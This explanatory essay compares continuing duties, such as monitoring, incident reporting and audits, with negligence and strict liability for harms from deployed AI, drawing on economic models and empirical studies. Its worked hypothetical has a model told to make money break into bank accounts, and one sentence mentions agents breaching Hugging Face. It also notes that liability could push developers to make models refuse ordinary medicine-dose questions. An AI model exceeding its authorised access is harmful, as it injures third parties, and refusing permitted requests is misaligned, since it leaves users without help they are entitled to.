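# Continuing duties and after-the-fact liability for harms from deployed AI

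## The two approaches and why rare severe failures are the hard case

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems can face two kinds of legal pressure to prevent harm once the systems are in use. Continuing duties apply for as long as a system is in use, whether or not it has harmed anyone. They require the developer to monitor the system's behavior, correct faults, report certain events to a public authority and let outsiders examine its safety work. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm after it has happened, which injured people normally enforce by suing. Many countries use both for medicines, cars and chemical plants.

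How to combine the two approaches for AI is an open political question. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. It lists the choice between preventing harms and responding to them among seven factors in the design of such laws. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that liability is inadequate for governing the most capable systems, and that governments or neutral experts urgently need powers to investigate risks before harm occurs. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a proposal from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would instead make the developers of the most powerful models pay for any catastrophe they cause, however careful they had been. The question has been a practical one since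 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Forms of liability

Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes strict liability as mainly a rule for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under either rule, the claimant has to show that the defendant caused the harm. In a negligence case, the court must also establish what precautions the defendant took and which would have been reasonable, and for a new technology few people outside the company may know this.

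Statutes and industry standards help courts decide what counts as reasonable. If a company broke a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, a US court will often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Departing from an industry's safety standards also counts heavily against a defendant. But obeying every regulation does not usually guarantee that a company escapes liability.

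Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by a defective product, such as one with a flawed design or a missing warning. Van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix of strict standards and standards close to negligence, with large differences between US states, although lawyers often describe it as strict.

### Continuing duties and approval before release

Monitoring means collecting and studying information about a system while people use it, such as logs, complaints and unusual patterns of behaviour. Incident reporting means telling an authority about an incident, an event in which the system caused harm or could have done so. The law has to set a reporting threshold, which defines the incidents a developer must report. A high threshold may leave out near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. An audit is an examination of the developer's safety practices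 by someone outside the team responsible for them. A duty to correct requires the developer to repair, restrict or withdraw a system after someone finds a fault.

These all differ from approval before release, under which a company may not put a product on the market until a regulator agrees. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal interventions by when they happen: before an act, after an act whether or not harm follows, or after harm. A city that forbids a restaurant to open until it passes a safety inspection intervenes before the act. A fine for unmarked exits comes after the act, and the restaurant owes it even if there is never a fire. Injured diners can sue only after a fire has harmed them.

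Continuing duties mostly work like the fine for unmarked exits, in that a developer that conceals a reportable incident owes a penalty even if nobody was hurt. These duties can also prevent further acts, as when a regulator orders a company to withdraw a system. But they cannot stop the original release, so they offer little protection against a disaster on the first day. Requiring approval before release can stop it, but approval rests on tests and predictions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points out that some AI harms emerge only when a system interacts with real users and surroundings, and even sophisticated advance classification of risks cannot reliably anticipate them.

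### One failure from release to payment

In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical cases, some months after a general-purpose model is released, a user tells it to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. A longer version of the case shows where each legal tool applies.

Suppose the developer releases the model in March. In May the logs show a handful of sessions, out of millions, in which the model tried passwords that no user had given it. In August the model gets into a bank's payment system and queues several transfers, but a clerk notices and cancels them before any money moves. In December the same behaviour appears in thousands of sessions at once. Accounts at dozens of banks are empty, payments stop for days, and the losses exceed what the developer owns. Banks and customers sue the following spring, and the parties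 settle four years later.

| Stage | Continuing duties | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Release (March) | Monitoring and reporting channels must work from the first day. | Nobody has a claim, but the developer can already weigh the damages it might one day owe. |
| Early warning signs (May) | Monitoring should pick up the odd log-ins, and a duty to correct may require a fix. An auditor can check how staff handled them. | Nobody has a claim. What staff know and do now may become evidence later. |
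| Near miss (August) | The developer must report the event if it meets the reporting threshold. A regulator may order changes or warn other developers. | The bank has lost no money and so has little or nothing to claim. |
| Harm (December) | The developer must report, contain the damage and correct or withdraw the model. | Claims for damages arise. |
| Lawsuit | The duties continue for any system still in use. | Claimants must prove causation. In negligence they must also prove a lack of reasonable care, and in product liability a defect. |
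| Payment | The developer owes fines for any duty it broke. | The developer pays damages, as far as its assets and insurance reach. |

Continuing duties give people outside the company a chance to step in between May and December, though they may still miss it. Monitoring can overlook a few sessions in millions, the August event can fall below the reporting threshold, and a regulator can receive the report and not act on it. Private parties also have one early remedy, the injunction, which is a court order to stop dangerous conduct. Shavell treats injunctions as close to safety regulation, except that private parties bring them. The bank could seek one in August if it could work out whose model had entered its systems.

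Liability can prevent harm only if developers anticipate having to pay for it. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster in five years has a reason to test more thoroughly and investigate now. The strength of that reason depends on the developer's own estimates of the risk and of its chances in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that several years or even decades may pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, but that the threat of protracted litigation can itself influence how companies behave.

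### What makes rare severe failures different

A rare severe failure is unlikely in any given year, but it could kill many people or cause damage that exceeds the developer's assets. The December disaster would qualify because its damage would exceed those assets.

Rare severe failures leave little data. If a system has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90 per cent. If the yearly chance is only 1 in 1,000, that probability is about 99 per cent. Ten years without a disaster therefore give an engineer or an insurer hardly any help in telling these risks apart, although one is ten times the other. By contrast, a fault that injures one user in 10,000 each year causes about a hundred injuries in the first year if the product has a million users, which is enough for people to see a pattern.

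Where there is no data on how often a failure occurs, people rely on expert opinion, and AI experts disagree widely. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the probability that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 per cent, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25 per cent or higher. Tran calls this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can attach a reliable probability to the outcome, and concludes that governments rely too much on prevention and should prepare better for what follows harm. That is a good argument for having compensation ready but a weaker one for relying on liability to deter, because a developer that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster cannot estimate the damages it should expect to pay.

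The damage may also exceed what the developer can pay, and the excess gives it no further financial reason to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls the most extreme harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the judgment.

Waiting to learn from harm also has drawbacks. When accidents are frequent, each claim reveals some facts, judges refine what reasonable care means, and other companies adjust. Even then, the law develops only as fast as cases reach the courts, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment. With a rare severe failure, the first case to learn from may be the disaster itself. Near misses could provide some of the same knowledge with far less harm, but only if someone able to act on them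 hears about them and they resemble the coming disaster, which is not guaranteed.

### Shavell's four considerations

Economists' standard comparison of liability with regulation uses four considerations from Shavell (1984), *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*: whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer. On this basis, Shavell judged it broadly sensible that society already relies mainly on liability for typical accidents and on direct constraints for serious hazards to health and the environment.

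On knowledge alone, the better approach is the one that leaves the decision to the better-informed party. Shavell reasons that if the state does not know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, it will struggle to set the right penalty for leaving the wire there and does better to make the owner pay for any injury. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of paying later will hardly influence them, so early regulation works better unless the state can tell them of the danger.

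*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formalizes the argument and adds a further difficulty for regulators. In the model, the regulator knows how potential harm varies across companies but not how much harm any particular company could cause, so it sets one standard suited to the average. If one company could cause $50 million of harm and another $150 million, both must take the care appropriate to $100 million. The safer company then spends too much on care and the more dangerous one too little. However, the model takes the regulator's knowledge as given and treats regulation as a standard of care that companies must meet before they may operate. Monitoring and incident reporting are partly ways to improve the regulator's knowledge, so this objection is weaker against them than against a fixed technical standard.

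Ability to pay matters more as harm becomes rarer and larger. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, which outweighs the benefit. Liability will deter the person only if they own at least 500, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is equivalent to losing 50. A certain penalty for the act itself will deter anyone who owns at least 50. If the same expected harm came from a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 10,000, the person would need assets of 5,000 for liability to deter them, while 50 would still be enough for the penalty on the act. This advantage depends on the penalty being certain, so a regulator that seldom discovers violations loses much of it.

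The chance that an injurer will escape suit weakens liability in a similar way. Victims may not know who harmed them, or the harm may be spread so widely that no one finds it worthwhile to sue. Shavell's usual examples are health and environmental risks, where it can be hard to trace an illness to its source. Liability has the advantage when victims can easily tell who harmed them, because it gives them a reason to come forward with information that the state would otherwise have to pay inspectors to find.

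The 1983 model combines these two weaknesses in one expression. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the company minimises *x + p(x)h*. A company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of facing suit after an accident will instead minimise

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*,

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A company that could cause $100 million of harm, owns $40 million and has an even chance of escaping suit will therefore take only the care appropriate to a $20 million accident. Shavell shows that regulation is the better single tool when *q* or *y* is low enough, or when companies are so alike that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise liability is better. Over a wide middle range, using both beats either alone.

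That model omits administrative costs, which tend to favour liability. By the estimates Shavell cites, the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim, but it incurs those costs only when harm occurs, whereas monitoring, reports and audits cost money every year. If a disaster had a 1 per cent yearly probability and would lead to $500 million of legal costs, the expected legal cost would be $5 million a year. A system of duties that cost $20 million a year would be $15 million more expensive. But if the disaster did $10 billion of harm, the duties would recover that difference by lowering its yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.85 per cent.

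## How the prospect of paying damages changes a developer's choices

If a developer is rich enough to pay for any harm in full, Shavell's 1983 expression becomes simpler. The developer chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x + p(x) · q · L*.

Again, *p(x)* is the probability of harm when the developer spends *x* dollars on care, *L* is the damage, and *q* is the chance that victims both sue and win. The developer keeps spending as long as one more dollar on care lowers its expected damages, *p(x) · q · L*, by more than a dollar. If each dollar of care achieves less than the one before, the developer stops where −*p′(x) · q · L* = 1, where *p′(x)* is the change in probability from one more dollar. Society would do best if the developer stopped where −*p′(x) · L* = 1. The two points are the same only when *q* is 1, and a lower *q* makes the developer spend too little on care.

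Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the risk of a $500 million harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so the precaution is well worth its price. If victims are certain to sue and win, the precaution saves the developer $5 million in expected damages, and the developer takes it. If the probability *q* that victims sue and win is 0.3, the precaution saves the developer only $1.5 million, which is less than it costs, and the developer doesn't take it. The developer breaks even at *q* = 0.4.

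Delay weakens the incentive further. If the developer would pay damages five years later and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the $5 million saving is worth about $3.1 million today, and the precaution pays only if *q* is above 0.64. The calculation also depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. A developer that thinks the precaution would cut the risk from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent expects to save $500,000, and will skip it even if *q* is 1.

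Other consequences of a lawsuit, however, strengthen a developer's incentive to prevent harm. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found that reputational damage deterred companies more than the money they lost in court. Courts can also award punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and raise the payment above the actual harm. With *q* at 0.3, a total award of three and a third times the harm would restore the full incentive.

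The developer can repeat the calculation after release. Suppose it reviews its logs and raises its estimate of the risk to 6 per cent, and a $2 million repair would reduce the risk to 1 per cent. Even with *q* at 0.3, the repair would cut expected damages by $7.5 million, so the developer goes ahead. Liability can therefore prompt a developer to fix a system already in use, provided that it reviews the logs.

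### Care and scale under negligence and strict liability

The formula describes strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays no damages. Suppose a court would find that reasonable care required the $2 million precaution. The developer's expected costs for the precaution and damages are then as follows.

| Rule and chance that victims sue and win | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Does the developer take it? |
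|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, *q* = 1 | $10 million | $7 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, *q* = 0.3 | $3 million | $3.5 million | No |
| Negligence, *q* = 1 | $10 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Negligence, *q* = 0.3 | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |

Negligence does better at *q* = 0.3 because the precaution frees the developer from all liability, including liability for accidents that the precaution cannot prevent. Under negligence, the developer would take the precaution at any *q* above 0.2. But *q* is unlikely to be the same under both rules, since victims have more to prove under negligence. The advantage also disappears if the court asks whether the missing precaution would have prevented this particular accident, because half of these accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If only the developer's engineers know of the precaution, a court is unlikely to treat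 it as part of reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the developer still gains by taking it.

The rules differ more in their effect on how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. Even with the precaution in place, the example leaves $5 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that cost, so a careful developer has no financial reason to offer the system less widely. Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the scenery against the added risk.

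Suppose the developer could offer its model in one more market, where it would earn $3 million after paying for precautions but cause another $5 million in expected harm. When *q* is 1, the developer stays out under strict liability but enters under negligence. If its profit is the only benefit, entering leaves society $2 million worse off.

### Weil's case for strict liability and Ramakrishnan's reply

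Van der Merwe and colleagues gave liability a supporting role in governing the most capable AI systems. Weil answered them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem. In Weil's view, developers and their customers get most of the benefits of these systems, while people who had no say bear most of the risk.

The argument for strict liability rests on how courts handle negligence. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, observes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects a similarly narrow inquiry for AI, in which courts check whether the company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it was reasonable to build the system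 at all when so little was known about making it safe. In a manuscript of July 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from emergent behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. In those cases a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so the victim loses.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* treats frontier AI much like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

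Weil also argues that liability works when experts disagree about the size of a risk, because nobody has to settle the question in advance. Lawmakers can leave it unsettled, but developers still have to estimate the risk. Another claimed advantage is that only liability gives companies a continuous reason to improve safety after release. That claim comes from comparing liability with prescriptive rules and approval systems, but duties to monitor and correct can also provide such a reason.

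In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability cannot address some harms. Election interference is unlikely to lead to a successful claim, and no court could sensibly hold a developer liable for releasing information that helped rivals catch up and pushed the leading developers to hurry. Liability also does little to fund safety research that every company can use, and strict rules in one country may drive development to another.

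Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for these models, and argues that a court can treat the release itself as the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges sometimes keep such questions from juries, particularly where people customarily accept a risk, as they do with driving. Ramakrishnan sees no such custom excusing the release of a dangerous AI system. A developer that claimed it could not have prevented the model's behaviour would invite punitive damages, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had tried this defence. Developers had instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

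The standard in the drug case is hard to meet, however. A jury could more easily condemn a drug that nobody should take than a general-purpose model that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster. To find the model's release careless, the jury would have to weigh its benefits against a probability on which experts disagree. A developer can be found negligent for releasing a model, but when deciding whether to release it, the developer would have less reason to fear negligence liability than strict liability.

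Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that under strict liability a developer pays for all the harm without collecting all the benefit. In the example of the extra market, suppose other people would gain $4 million that the developer cannot charge for. The total benefit would then be $7 million, more than the $5 million of expected harm. Society would be better off if the developer entered, but strict liability would still keep it out.

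One of Ramakrishnan's cases is a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. Sometimes it will suggest a plausible but wrong answer, and a patient will die. A developer that had to pay for every such death might withhold the tool even if patients as a group benefited from it. A developer might also make a model refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of a medicine, because the developer loses little from a refusal and could be sued over an answer.

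Weil answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change how a model answers the question about doses, because the developer would still avoid a lawsuit by having the model refuse, and would keep the subsidy anyway. Only a subsidy tied to particular capabilities in particular circumstances would help, and few governments could administer one.

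A legislature could instead limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw this line clearly. If the list includes attacking a power grid unaided, it is hard to say whether it should also include finding flaws in complex software, which defenders need to do too. The Future of Life Institute's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by covering catastrophes, which a court can identify by the damage. It would not apply to doctors' chatbots, but it concentrates liability on the harms that developers are least able to pay for. Ramakrishnan's point about lost benefits would still apply to decisions about releasing the most capable models, and nobody has measured those benefits against the risk.

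### Small aircraft after 1994

The model predicts that companies take more care when they expect to pay more in damages. This is hard to test because a change in liability usually alters the behaviour of makers and users together. The General Aviation Revitalization Act, a 1994 US law, offered an unusual chance to separate the two effects. Before the law, makers of small aircraft could be sued over any plane they had ever built, and planes from the 1930s were still flying. The law ended their product liability for an aircraft once it was 18 years old.

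Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared accidents among aircraft older and younger than 18 years, before and after the law. They sampled 20,000 of the roughly 210,000 aircraft on the US register between 1982 and 2003, for a total of 367,176 aircraft-years, and controlled for age, model, year of manufacture and use. When the owners of an aircraft lost the right to sue its maker, its chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, from a base of 0.74 per cent a year. A separate test of only the aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed gave almost the same figure. The published version reports a fall of about 13.6 per cent, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

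Helland and Tabarrok found no fall when they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, which supports the result. Comparing only aircraft aged 17 and 19 gave weaker support, because the fall of about 15 per cent was not statistically significant.

Owners and pilots appear to have become more careful once they could no longer expect compensation from the maker. They flew much less at night, retired older aircraft sooner, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Economists call their earlier behavior moral hazard, which means taking less care when someone else will bear part of the cost.

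The study does not test whether liability makes manufacturers careful. They had built these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, so Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the behaviour of users. A similar effect on users is plausible for AI where their own care can prevent the harm, but it does not arise when a model empties the bank accounts of people who have never used it.

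Liability can also affect safety by changing what people buy. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses in the small-aircraft industry rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They calculate that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent and left people flying older ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability. If it is right, heavy liability on new products can keep more dangerous old ones in use. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises a related concern about inventions, which may be safer overall than the products they replace but carry unfamiliar risks that courts find harder to judge.

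### State tort reforms and accidental deaths

From the mid-1980s, many US states passed tort reforms, laws that limit lawsuits or the damages courts can award. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) used these laws to study whether weaker liability leads to more deaths. They compared death rates across states from 1981 to 2000, excluding motor vehicle deaths and adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption, hospital beds and other factors.

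Four reforms were associated with fewer deaths: caps on damages for pain and suffering (3.5 per cent fewer), a higher standard of proof for punitive damages (2.6 per cent), limits on product liability (3.8 per cent) and limits on interest that builds up before judgment (4.9 per cent). Deaths were 4.7 per cent higher under reforms that had courts reduce the award by what the victim's own insurance paid, and 2.4 per cent higher under reforms that only let juries hear about those payments. Rubin and Shepherd associate the reforms as a whole with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

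They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find, and that potential victims became more careful, but they cannot separate these explanations with their data. The two insurance reforms fit the basic model better because they can leave an injurer paying nothing, which removes the reason to take care.

Much of the result did not hold when Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own long-term trend. The associations with product liability reform and the standard of proof for punitive damages vanished, while the cap on damages for pain and suffering remained weakly associated with fewer deaths. The clearest surviving association was the rise in deaths where courts subtracted insurance payments from damages, which supports the view that liability deters.

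*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) found the opposite overall effect for motor vehicles, with reforms between 1980 and 2000 leading to about 7,500 more deaths. The effects of some individual reforms also reversed. Subtracting insurance payments from damages was associated with fewer vehicle deaths, and the higher standard of proof for punitive damages with more. Either the same law affects different accidents in opposite ways, or the method is picking up other differences between states.

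Comparisons between states are also a poor way to measure how liability affects product design. A company that sells one design nationwide has little reason to change it when one state changes its law, and the same is true of an AI developer that offers one model in every state. Rubin and Shepherd acknowledge that their method misses effects that work through national markets.

*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) gives some evidence that potential injurers respond to liability. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, however small its part in the accident. Accidental death rates fell in states that reformed the rule, which Carvell and colleagues consider consistent with injurers taking more care. However, Rubin and Shepherd's main estimate showed no significant effect for the same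 reform.

### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, weigh the overall costs and benefits of product liability. They argue that makers of widely sold products, such as cars and medicines, already have two strong reasons to be careful, because customers avoid products they think dangerous and regulators set safety rules. They therefore count in liability's favour only the safety it adds beyond what customers and regulators already achieve. They found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied, and they set this against the high cost of lawsuits.

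Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call this evidence "surprisingly scant". They say the studies were inconclusive and tested whether strict liability deters unsafe products better than negligence does. Polinsky and Shavell's argument would remove both kinds of liability for widely sold products, and comparing the two cannot show what would happen without either. Goldberg and Zipursky doubt that any body of law could meet a demand for statistical proof of its benefits. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust regulators and markets too much, and ignore the principle that people wrongfully injured by a company should be able to hold it to account.

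The criticism of the evidence is convincing. Failing to measure an effect does not show that the effect is zero, especially when regulation was in force throughout. If Goldberg and Zipursky describe the studies correctly, the studies bear more on the choice between Weil's rule and Ramakrishnan's than on whether to have liability at all, but they settle neither question.

Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning also supports AI developers less than their conclusion suggests. It depends on strong regulation, and Ramakrishnan calls advance regulation of foundation models (the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems) "anemic". It also depends on victims being customers. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes, because strangers cannot punish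 the company by buying elsewhere. Weil makes the same argument about third parties harmed by AI.

### Frequent accidents and rare ones

All the measured results concern frequent accidents. Helland and Tabarrok's sample had 1,778 aircraft accidents in 1993 alone, 339 of them fatal. Rubin and Shepherd counted tens of thousands of deaths a year, mostly from ordinary causes such as falls, poisonings, drownings and fires. Many of these deaths involved no product that a maker could have improved. The products in Polinsky and Shavell's review sell so widely that injuries soon show a pattern. Their examples of an oil spill and a chemical explosion come closest to a rare, severe failure, but Polinsky and Shavell support that part of the argument with reasoning, not accident data.

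The same methods could not measure how liability affects rare, severe failures. Suppose stricter liability reduced the yearly chance of a disaster by 11 per cent, from 1 per cent to 0.89 per cent. A researcher would need about 120,000 developer-years of data under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With ten frontier developers under each rule, collecting that data would take 12,000 years.

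## When the damage is larger than the developer can pay

The previous examples assumed that the developer could pay for any harm in full. A judgment-proof developer could not pay all the damages a court might award, so its calculation replaces *L* with min(*L*, *A*), the smaller of the damage and its assets, as in Shavell's 1983 model. To set aside the chance of escaping a lawsuit, suppose that *q* is 1.

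In Ramakrishnan's example, a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of damage, and the developer has $5 billion in assets. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, or do nothing and leave the probability of the catastrophe at 2 per cent. Under strict liability, the expected totals (the cost of the regime plus expected damage) are as follows.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
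|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Moving from basic to comprehensive would cost $190 million and cut expected harm by $1.8 billion, but would save the developer only $45 million in expected damages.

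A richer developer would choose the advanced regime if it owned more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive one if it owned more than $37.5 billion. It would not need the full $200 billion to make that choice, because safety costs little in this example compared with the harm. If the comprehensive regime cost $700 million, it would still be best for society, but only a developer with more than $162.5 billion would choose it.

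Limited assets also remove the reason to make a disaster smaller. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent risk of disaster. The disaster would destroy $1 trillion of property in one case and $5 trillion in the other. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either disaster, so under strict liability it picks whichever release is more profitable.

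### How far negligence softens the problem

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that took reasonable care keeps its assets even after a disaster. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for that regime and owe no damages. The basic regime would still have an expected total cost of $60 million, so the developer would choose the advanced one.

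This works only if the court does not require too much. If it requires the comprehensive regime, the developer will keep the basic one, because complying would cost $200 million and the basic regime has an expected cost of $60 million. The stricter standard therefore leaves society worse off. On these figures, negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced regime but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan writes that it does so for both. The developer would need more than $30 billion for negligence to make the comprehensive regime worthwhile, not much less than the $37.5 billion it would need under strict liability.

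The developer must also predict what a court will accept. If the basic regime would certainly count as negligent, the developer will pay for the advanced one only if it thinks a court is more than 60 per cent likely to accept it.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, on this view, the lawyers can't make that argument, and more of the decisions fall to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk.

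### Companies that are short of money

When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of losing those profits changes how much care a company takes. If a lawsuit is the main threat to the company's survival, it may take more care than is best for society. If the main threat is poor sales, it takes less care than one would expect from its limited assets alone.

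Suppose a start-up will be worth $10 billion if it raises more money this year and nothing if it fails. Releasing a model early would raise its chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent, which is worth $2 billion to its owners. It would also raise the risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1 to 3 per cent, which adds $4 billion of expected harm. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss rises by at most $200 million, and they release early.

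Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in a similar position, because they probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare disaster. Studies that Trout cites found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low operating margins. These findings fit the model, but such companies may simply lack the money to spend on safety.

Whether today's developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout examined whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid. Many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, but OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had put in more money.

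Trout concluded that the race for market share and overconfidence about rare events are bigger problems for the industry than limited assets. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. If that is right, making developers richer or better insured would change less than the table suggests.

Harm can exceed the $20 billion limit on insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. The largest technology companies could pay for a disaster like NotPetya, but no company could pay for one on the scale of the pandemic.

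### Evidence from oil, chemicals and other hazardous industries

Several studies have examined how companies behave when the amount they stand to lose changes. These studies test the judgment-proof problem more directly than studies of US tort reform do, because those reforms changed many features of lawsuits at once.

Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds, financial guarantees the state can use if a producer breaks the rules or abandons a well. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used records of the state's producers to compare their behaviour before and after the change. Some producers left the industry, mainly those with poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smaller producers cut their output, and environmental results improved. This is what the model predicts if some producers had been profitable only because they could leave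 others to pay for the damage.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court gave parent companies stronger protection from liability for pollution by their subsidiaries. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) found that toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants then rose, and they attribute the rise to lower spending on pollution control. A large AI developer could likewise put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. The developer would then have less reason to be careful, unless courts could hold it liable for harm the subsidiary caused.

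Companies may also structure themselves so that whichever entity does the dangerous work has few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared US industries and found that the number of small companies had grown more where workers faced long-term health hazards. Avoiding liability is a plausible reason, but other differences between the industries could also explain the result.

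Together these studies are good evidence that limited liability leads companies to take less care. But they measure spills, emissions and abandoned wells, which are common enough to count. Applying the result to a disaster that has never happened relies on the reasoning in the model.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

The US nuclear industry faced this problem from the start. Insurers would not cover the first commercial reactors, and both insurers and power companies said they needed government backing. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which now covers the cost of an accident through layers of funding.

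1. The operator must buy private insurance, which American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies, provides.
2. If the damage exceeds that policy, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to the rest. Congress added this layer in 1975.
3. Above those two layers, the Act caps what the industry must pay. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry, and point out that it does nothing to limit the harm itself.

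At first, the government also promised to cover part of the damage itself. According to Trout, it later phased out that promise because it worried operators would take less care if the public paid.

The scheme directs claims to the operator, so victims know whom to claim against, and they do not have to prove negligence. Kierans and colleagues note that operators also remain liable for harm that other people cause if poor security at the plant made it possible. The scheme also makes more money available than one operator could pay alone.

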